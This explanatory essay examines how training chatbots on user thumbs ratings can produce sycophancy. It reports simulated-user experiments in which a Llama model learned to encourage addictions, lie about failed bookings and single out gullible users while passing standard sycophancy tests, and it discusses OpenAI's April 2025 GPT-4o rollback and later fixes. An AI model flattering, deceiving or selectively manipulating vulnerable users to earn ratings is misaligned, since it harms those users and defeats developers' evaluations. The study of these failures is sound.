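The users' preference is the same in every row, but sycophancy falls in the first two rows and rises in the last. The direction changes at w = 0.5, where the two signals cancel. A perfect study of these users would establish the +1 but not the −0.5 or the weight, which depend on the company's other signals and decisions.

In the row for w = 0.3, the chatbot becomes less sycophantic than it was before training, but without the thumbs ratings agreement would have dropped further, to 21 percent. The company would see this only if it trained a second model without the thumbs signal. Otherwise, it might conclude that the ratings did no harm.

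Training pressure amplifies whichever signal is stronger. Doubling the pressure doubles g, which raises agreement from 41 to 54 percent at w = 1 and lowers it from 26 to 22 percent at w = 0.3.

The main signal may also be weaker for some questions. It might reliably penalise agreement when a user gets a date wrong, but contribute only −0.1 when a user asks about opening a bakery, because the reward model can't distinguish a sound plan from a bad one. With w at 0.3, agreement would then rise to 34 percent for bakery questions, but a test made up of factual questions would show an improvement because agreement on dates would fall to 26 percent.

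### Training on simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when user ratings dominate the reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they observed that companies had good reasons to train on thumbs ratings. The ratings cost nothing, fit the commercial aim of satisfying customers, and could help a chatbot adapt to each person.

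The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Its users were also language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and in most settings a second copy of Llama played the user and rated the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10 from that person's point of view. The simulated users were bad at giving thumbs ratings only occasionally, so the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as having a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as having a thumbs-down.

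The chatbot was trained on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes answers labelled good more likely and answers labelled bad less likely. KTO doesn't need two answers to the same prompt. The updated chatbot then talked to new simulated users, whose ratings provided the data for the next round. This repeated until ratings stopped improving.

Williams and colleagues chose four settings in which they expected trouble.

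| Setting | Situation | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, gambling or theft | Support for giving in | To encourage the user and leave out the consequences |
| Booking | A booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, stall or talk the user out of booking |
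| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To play down the risks so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | A user's question reveals a political opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour began within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about taking medicine from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and said it was proud of her. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

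The therapy and politics settings most closely match the sycophancy measured in studies of paid raters. The chatbot already agreed with users about politics fairly often, and training increased that agreement. Lying about a failed reservation doesn't flatter anyone, so the booking results show a different problem, closer to the false claims about televisions in Liang and colleagues' experiment.

### Picking out the users who can be won over

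Not everyone who asks for help with an addiction would reward a chatbot for encouraging it. In a second version of the therapy setting, most simulated users therefore gave high ratings to sound advice, and only a minority rewarded encouragement of the addiction. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user, which described those in the minority as gullible or heavily dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

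The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the minority even when that group was only 2 percent of users, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the group shrank.

The formulas of Shapira and colleagues apply to each prompt separately, and the prompt includes whatever the chatbot knows about the user. Suppose agreement lowers the score for 98 percent of users and raises it for the other 2 percent. Its average effect on the score is strongly negative, but a chatbot that can tell the groups apart will still drift towards agreement with the 2 percent. A developer who looked only at the average rating of agreeable answers would expect sycophancy to fall.

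The word "gullible" in a profile might seem too obvious a cue, so Williams and colleagues tried others, this time with equal numbers of both kinds of user. In one experiment the profiles differed only in favourite colour, red or blue, and only users who liked red rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned this rule faster than the one about gullibility.

In another experiment, both groups began with identical messages, and the chatbot had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It encouraged harmful behaviour in 75 percent of conversations with the susceptible users and in 20 percent of conversations with the others, whom it had evidently misjudged.

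### Safeguards that helped only partly

Williams and colleagues tried to keep teaching the chatbot good behaviour while it learned from users by mixing examples from hh-rlhf, or from a similar safety dataset, into every round. This made little difference in the therapy setting, even when such examples made up as much as three quarters of the training data.

Another remedy is to remove bad examples. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to veto conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, so that a thumbs-up for them no longer counted. They tried several versions, including one with a graded scale of harm and one that used vetoed answers as negative examples. Most reduced the harm somewhat, but none was clearly best.

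In the therapy and politics settings, the veto removed most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave badly from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the chatbot from lying about reservations, but the chatbot learned to raise doubts about the trip instead. The judge was worse at recognising this, even though it was shown the error messages and told to look for deception.

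Standard tests often missed the change. Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbots two of the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and a test for toxic language. Scores frequently stayed close to the original model's, even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful answers. When only 2 percent of users had done so, the differences disappeared. The tests didn't include the kind of person or situation that the chatbots had learned to react to. Adding safety data improved the scores without making the chatbots much safer in the therapy setting.

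A developer would have had a better chance of noticing the problem by reading conversations like those used in training. A language model could reliably identify bad answers in such conversations in the therapy and politics settings, but not the subtler ones about bookings and risky choices. Asking the chatbot to write out its reasoning was less useful, because it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

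### What simulated users can show

The main objection to the experiment is that no person rated anything. The researchers decided what their simulated users would like, and in the therapy setting they told some of these users to like encouragement. The researchers concede that parts of the design are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and risky choices that lead to better ratings.

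Williams and colleagues reply that their argument doesn't depend on typical users, because their result with 2 percent of users means that a small minority is enough. There are several reasons to expect such a minority: some people like having their opinions confirmed, some rate an answer before its effects appear, some can't see what the chatbot did, and a few may reward bad behaviour on purpose. Repeating the experiment with real people would be expensive and would expose some of them to a chatbot that encourages them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues instead cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human evaluators' feedback taught models to mislead those evaluators about factual and coding questions.

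The reply is convincing about what training can do. If some users reward harmful answers and the chatbot can recognise those users, an ordinary training method will teach it to give them harmful answers. But the reply doesn't establish how many such users a company has, or how often they rate answers.

The simulated ratings were also far more common than real ones. The researchers labelled one conversation in eight, whereas Meta's users gave a heart to about one message in a thousand. At Meta's rate, a group making up 2 percent of users would give about 20 hearts per million messages, which may be too few to learn from, but 20,000 per billion.

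In most of the experiments, the simulated ratings were also the only reward, so no other signal opposed them as the −0.5 did in the two-signal example. Meta combined heart reactions with other rewards, and its chatbot mainly became more cheerful. But Meta's published results are mostly averages, which could hide harm to a small group of users.

Williams and colleagues expected that paid annotators and AI judges could be manipulated too, but thought that users posed a further risk. A chatbot normally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so a trick has to work on annotators in general. A user reveals a lot about herself in the conversation, and the chatbot may remember more from earlier ones. The researchers name one exception, the workers who rated their own conversations for Anthropic, since a chatbot could learn about them as they talked.

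## What did thumbs data contribute to the GPT-4o update of April 2025?

Five months after Williams and colleagues published their simulations, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that it had trained partly on real users' thumbs ratings. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained itself in two posts, a short one on 29 April 2025 and a longer one on 2 May.

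### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. In the longer post, OpenAI admits that the new model, as well as flattering users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Users complained almost immediately. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Willison (2025), a blogger who follows AI products, cited a Reddit post by someone who had proposed selling excrement on a stick. ChatGPT had called the idea genius and recommended investing $30,000.

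OpenAI spent two days monitoring usage and feedback. By Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. This reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday, 28 April, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, a process that took about 24 hours.

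### How users' reactions shaped the update

The most direct influence was in training, where the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT.

Users' reactions also helped OpenAI choose which model to release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that engineers made many versions of the update with slightly different training recipes. OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then gave them to some users in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. This return rate had become an important measure at OpenAI, which had begun tracking usage closely in early 2023.

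Picking the winner of such a test works like best-of-N sampling applied to whole models. Suppose OpenAI tested five candidates that differed in how much they flattered, and that flattery had a correlation of 0.5 with success among users. If both follow a bell curve, the most successful of the five will average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean in success, and so about 0.58 above the mean in flattery. OpenAI could have ended up with an unusually flattering model this way even if none of the candidates had learned from thumbs ratings.

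The last influence was on the decision to launch. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had tried HH and thought it felt off, according to a team member who spoke to the reporters. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI's own account describes the warning more vaguely. It says some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and sycophancy was not an explicit part of the hands-on testing.

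Thumbs ratings counted both in the reward used to train the update and in the A/B tests OpenAI ran before launch. Those tests and OpenAI's other evaluations looked good, but the launch process had no test that could show whether the update was sycophantic. OpenAI launched it because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, a decision it later called wrong.

### What OpenAI said about the cause

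In its first post, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback. In its second, it said the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have helped make the model sycophantic once they were combined.

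OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. The company never said how much the thumbs data had contributed, and it did not present them as the only cause.

Other accounts are more definite. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) reported that the problem seemed to stem from the thumbs buttons. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams at OpenAI examined what went into HH and found that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. Employees may have learned more after OpenAI published its early assessment. But their article doesn't describe how the teams reached this finding, so it's unclear whether they retrained the model without the ratings or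 inferred the cause from the training recipe.

OpenAI's statement that the changes weakened the primary signal doesn't show whether the thumbs ratings only diluted that signal or also pushed the model towards sycophancy. In the earlier example of competing reward signals, a main signal that favours corrections lowers agreement with false beliefs from 30 to 21 percent. If the company transfers 30 percent of that signal's weight to thumbs ratings, and the users who click don't care about agreement either way, agreement rises to 23 percent. Almost any new signal would cause similar dilution. If the users who click like agreement as much as the users in that example, agreement rises to 29 percent. OpenAI's remark about agreeable answers suggests that it suspected the ratings did push towards sycophancy, but it published no measurements that would distinguish the two cases.

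The role of the other changes is also unclear. OpenAI had seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. A chatbot that remembers a user has more clues about whether that person welcomes flattery, and the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues readily used such clues. OpenAI did not explain how fresher data might have contributed.

It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs data was. The first post describes thumbs ratings as something OpenAI already used to teach its models, while the second says the update introduced an additional reward signal based on these ratings. Willison was surprised that this appeared to be the first time the ratings had influenced the model in this way, since OpenAI had been collecting them for years. The posts can both be accurate if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, for instance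 to select training examples. In that case, earlier versions of GPT-4o would also have learned from thumbs ratings, though less directly.

Some of ChatGPT's sycophancy predated the update. In March, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The version that OpenAI restored in April, known as GG, dated from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that chief executive Sam Altman had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and that GG was one of them. OpenAI returned to it anyway because going back further would have meant losing improvements in math, science and coding. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't have caused the sycophancy in GG.

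### Separating the thumbs signal from the other changes

The rollback removed all the changes at once, so it can't show which of them mattered. Neither post reports an experiment that compared otherwise identical models trained with and without the thumbs signal.

OpenAI probably had a version of the model with the new thumbs signal but without the update's other changes. The company says that it often tests minor changes to training independently before combining them, and that the changes in this update had looked good individually. It could have tested the thumbs-only version for sycophancy after the rollback.

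But one such test might not be enough, because OpenAI suspected that the changes had caused the damage in combination. The invented figures below show how often four versions of a chatbot might agree with a user's mistake.

| | Without the other changes | With the other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the thumbs signal | 10% | 12% |
| With the thumbs signal | 11% | 25% |

Adding the thumbs signal to the old model raises sycophancy by 1 point, but removing it from the finished update lowers sycophancy by 13 points. Both numbers correctly measure the signal's contribution, in different circumstances. A company that tested the changes one at a time would see increases of 1 and 2 points and expect sycophancy to total 13 percent, about half the real figure. Separating the effects of user feedback, memory and fresher data would take eight versions of the model, one for each combination.

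Han and colleagues came closer by varying only the weight on heart reactions. Their chatbot's tone changed, so it's plausible that a reaction signal could have changed GPT-4o's personality too. But they didn't measure sycophancy, so we can't tell from their results how much of GPT-4o's flattery came from the thumbs ratings.

### What held sycophancy in check?

OpenAI did not say who or what supplied its primary reward signal, so it is only an inference that paid raters had restrained the chatbot until users' ratings outweighed theirs. The signal might have come from a preference model trained on contractors' comparisons, as in InstructGPT, from language models that graded answers against the Model Spec, or from a mixture of sources.

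Nie and colleagues at Meta relied mainly on trained annotators for their reward, which makes the inference more plausible. If OpenAI did the same, paid raters supplied the signal that the update weakened.

But the same project shows that paying people to judge answers doesn't by itself protect against flattery. Meta asked its annotators to rank answers by how engaging they were, and a rater following that instruction could reasonably choose the more flattering answer. If OpenAI's primary signal did come from paid raters, it may have restrained flattery because of the instructions they were given, such as to mark down empty praise. A company could in principle give an AI grader the same instructions, but it can't instruct everyone who presses thumbs-up.

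### Why test users liked a model that the public mocked

The A/B results don't prove that users liked being flattered. The engineers who made the candidates were also trying to improve science, coding and what the article calls intuition. Some users may have put up with the compliments and returned to HH because it solved their problems better. OpenAI didn't publish the size of the test or its results for different kinds of conversation, so outsiders can't check this.

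The overall results may also have hidden problems in a few kinds of conversation. OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not focused on this use. Flattery in conversations about personal advice would hardly have affected the overall results if most people in the test were asking about other things.

The critics may have been a small minority. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call them OpenAI's "most vocal users". If 1 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had objected to the update, that would have been 5 million people, more than enough to fill social media with examples. In a test with 10,000 users, 1 percent would be 100 people, most of whom probably wouldn't have rated any responses.

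People also judged the model differently once they knew about the update. Altman announced on the Friday that it had improved ChatGPT's intelligence and personality, and users began comparing the model's answers in public. Some made up terrible ideas to see whether it would object. Like the paid workers who asked why it was important to add machine screws to pasta, they already knew the right answer, so they recognised the praise as a failure. A user who sincerely planned to open a cereal café would have been in the baker's position and might have been delighted with the same answer. Her thumbs-up would then have counted in the model's favour.

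Complaints about GPT-4o began right away, so fatigue with its flattery is unlikely to be the main reason for them, except perhaps among people who use ChatGPT for hours a day. Some users may still have grown tired of the flattery, as Kirk and colleagues' participants tired of warm chatbots.

User feedback helped persuade OpenAI to launch the update and later to withdraw it. The feedback that led to the launch came mostly from clicks and usage, whereas the public complaints were written and often included the offending answer, so anyone could see what was wrong.

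### New checks before launch

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, including personality and reliability, as possible reasons to block a launch. Testers' impressions could now be enough to stop a model even when the A/B tests looked good. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some AI experts were astonished it didn't already have any, and point out that Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

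OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch. These volunteers are no more representative of ordinary users than people who click thumbs, and they may like the product even more. But they expect to give direct feedback, so they can explain that an answer was pleasant but wrong, which they couldn't do with a thumbs-up alone.

These measures change how OpenAI interprets users' reactions before a launch. For training, OpenAI promised in the first post to revise how it collects and uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Three months later, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether a user liked an answer in the moment. It did not say there whether thumbs ratings were still part of the reward,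 what weight they had or how it would measure usefulness months later.

In the same post, OpenAI says that it cares less about clicks and time spent than about whether people got what they came for. It still looks at whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But HH had done well on daily returns, so this measure alone would not have stopped the April update.

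The reward model that Han and colleagues trained at Meta predicted the rate of heart reactions so accurately that they suggested using it to block the launch of any model likely to earn fewer hearts. They recommended combining it with checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, since by itself it would mainly reward a positive tone. Even so, if a company let a low score block a launch by itself, the check could work against OpenAI's new ones, because it might reject a less sycophantic chatbot for being likely to earn fewer hearts.

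Meta drew a different warning sign from a failed release. Nie and colleagues had overfitted the twelfth version of their characters to their reward model. The reward model scored the new version's answers above the old version's 70.7 percent of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7 percent of the time on prompts from internal testers. In the live test, one measure of engagement barely changed and another fell by 2.9 percent. The team has since treated a win rate above 65 percent, or a large gap between the two sets of prompts, as a sign of overfitting. This rule helps to catch a model whose reward model scores overstate how much users like it. It would not necessarily have caught HH, which users in the test liked.

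### Sycophancy as a reward signal of its own

With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI began to penalise sycophancy directly. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5*, quotes the system card, OpenAI's report on the model's training and safety tests. OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use, and used the scores as a reward signal. It said that changing the system prompt is easy but has less effect than changing the training.

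This resembles the penalty that Shapira and colleagues later analysed. Both can counteract a preference for sycophancy wherever it comes from, so OpenAI doesn't need to find out which ratings had favoured flattery. Both work only to the extent that the scoring detects sycophancy.

PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article from October 2026, reports that sycophantic answers in OpenAI's targeted tests fell from 14.5 percent with GPT-4o to under 6 percent with GPT-5. It also reports that in OpenAI's early measurements on real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying ones. The results from real conversations are more convincing, because they don't depend on OpenAI's choice of test questions. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the penalty may not account for the whole drop. If OpenAI used similar scoring in training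 and in these measurements, it may also have missed the kinds of sycophancy that the model had not learned to avoid.

Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced unprecedented competitive pressure. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year. By then customers could choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". People who like warmth can therefore have it without OpenAI training the chatbot to be warmer for everyone, but choosing a friendly personality doesn't mean a user wants the chatbot to approve a faulty budget.

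A year later, PCWPlus reported that OpenAI was putting more and more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when necessary. The article still relied on the GPT-5 measurements from 2025 and gave no details about how the company now used thumbs ratings.

### A Grok model that users preferred

xAI published both user preference results and sycophancy scores for its Grok 4.1 model. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company gave early builds to a growing share of its users between 1 and 14 November 2025 without announcing it. In blind comparisons on live traffic, the new model beat its predecessor 64.78 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that win rate corresponds to a score difference of 0.61, about 1.5 times the 0.41 difference between praise and correction in the bakery example.

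xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports the models' scores on Sharma and colleagues' test of answer sycophancy, in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The table also shows how often the models lied in a separate test that gave them an incentive to do so.

| Model | Sycophancy rate | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning before it answers | 0.19 | 0.49 |
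| Grok 4.1, answering directly | 0.23 | 0.46 |

The sycophancy rate roughly tripled, even though xAI had trained the new model to be less sycophantic and found that this training helped. xAI released the model anyway. Like HH, Grok 4.1 did well with users and became more sycophantic, but this time the developer had measured the sycophancy and published the result the day it announced the model.

The figures don't show that user preferences made Grok more sycophantic. xAI describes the live comparisons as a way to evaluate the model and doesn't mention training on them. It used other AI models as judges to improve Grok's style, personality and helpfulness. xAI also used human feedback in training, but the model card doesn't specify whether this came from users or contractors. The increase in sycophancy could have come from the AI judges, the human feedback or something else in the training.

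The figures also don't show that users preferred Grok 4.1 because it agreed with them more. xAI had also tried to make it more perceptive, more creative and less prone to factual errors. When a user wrote that she missed her cat, the old model offered condolences and asked for a favourite memory, while the new one wrote about the quiet spots where the cat used to sleep. Many people would prefer the second answer, and nothing in it needs correcting. The sycophancy test covers only wrong answers to factual questions, so it can't detect whether Grok also became more willing to praise a bad business plan. xAI could learn more by checking, in the comparisons it already has, how often users who were wrong chose the more agreeable answer.
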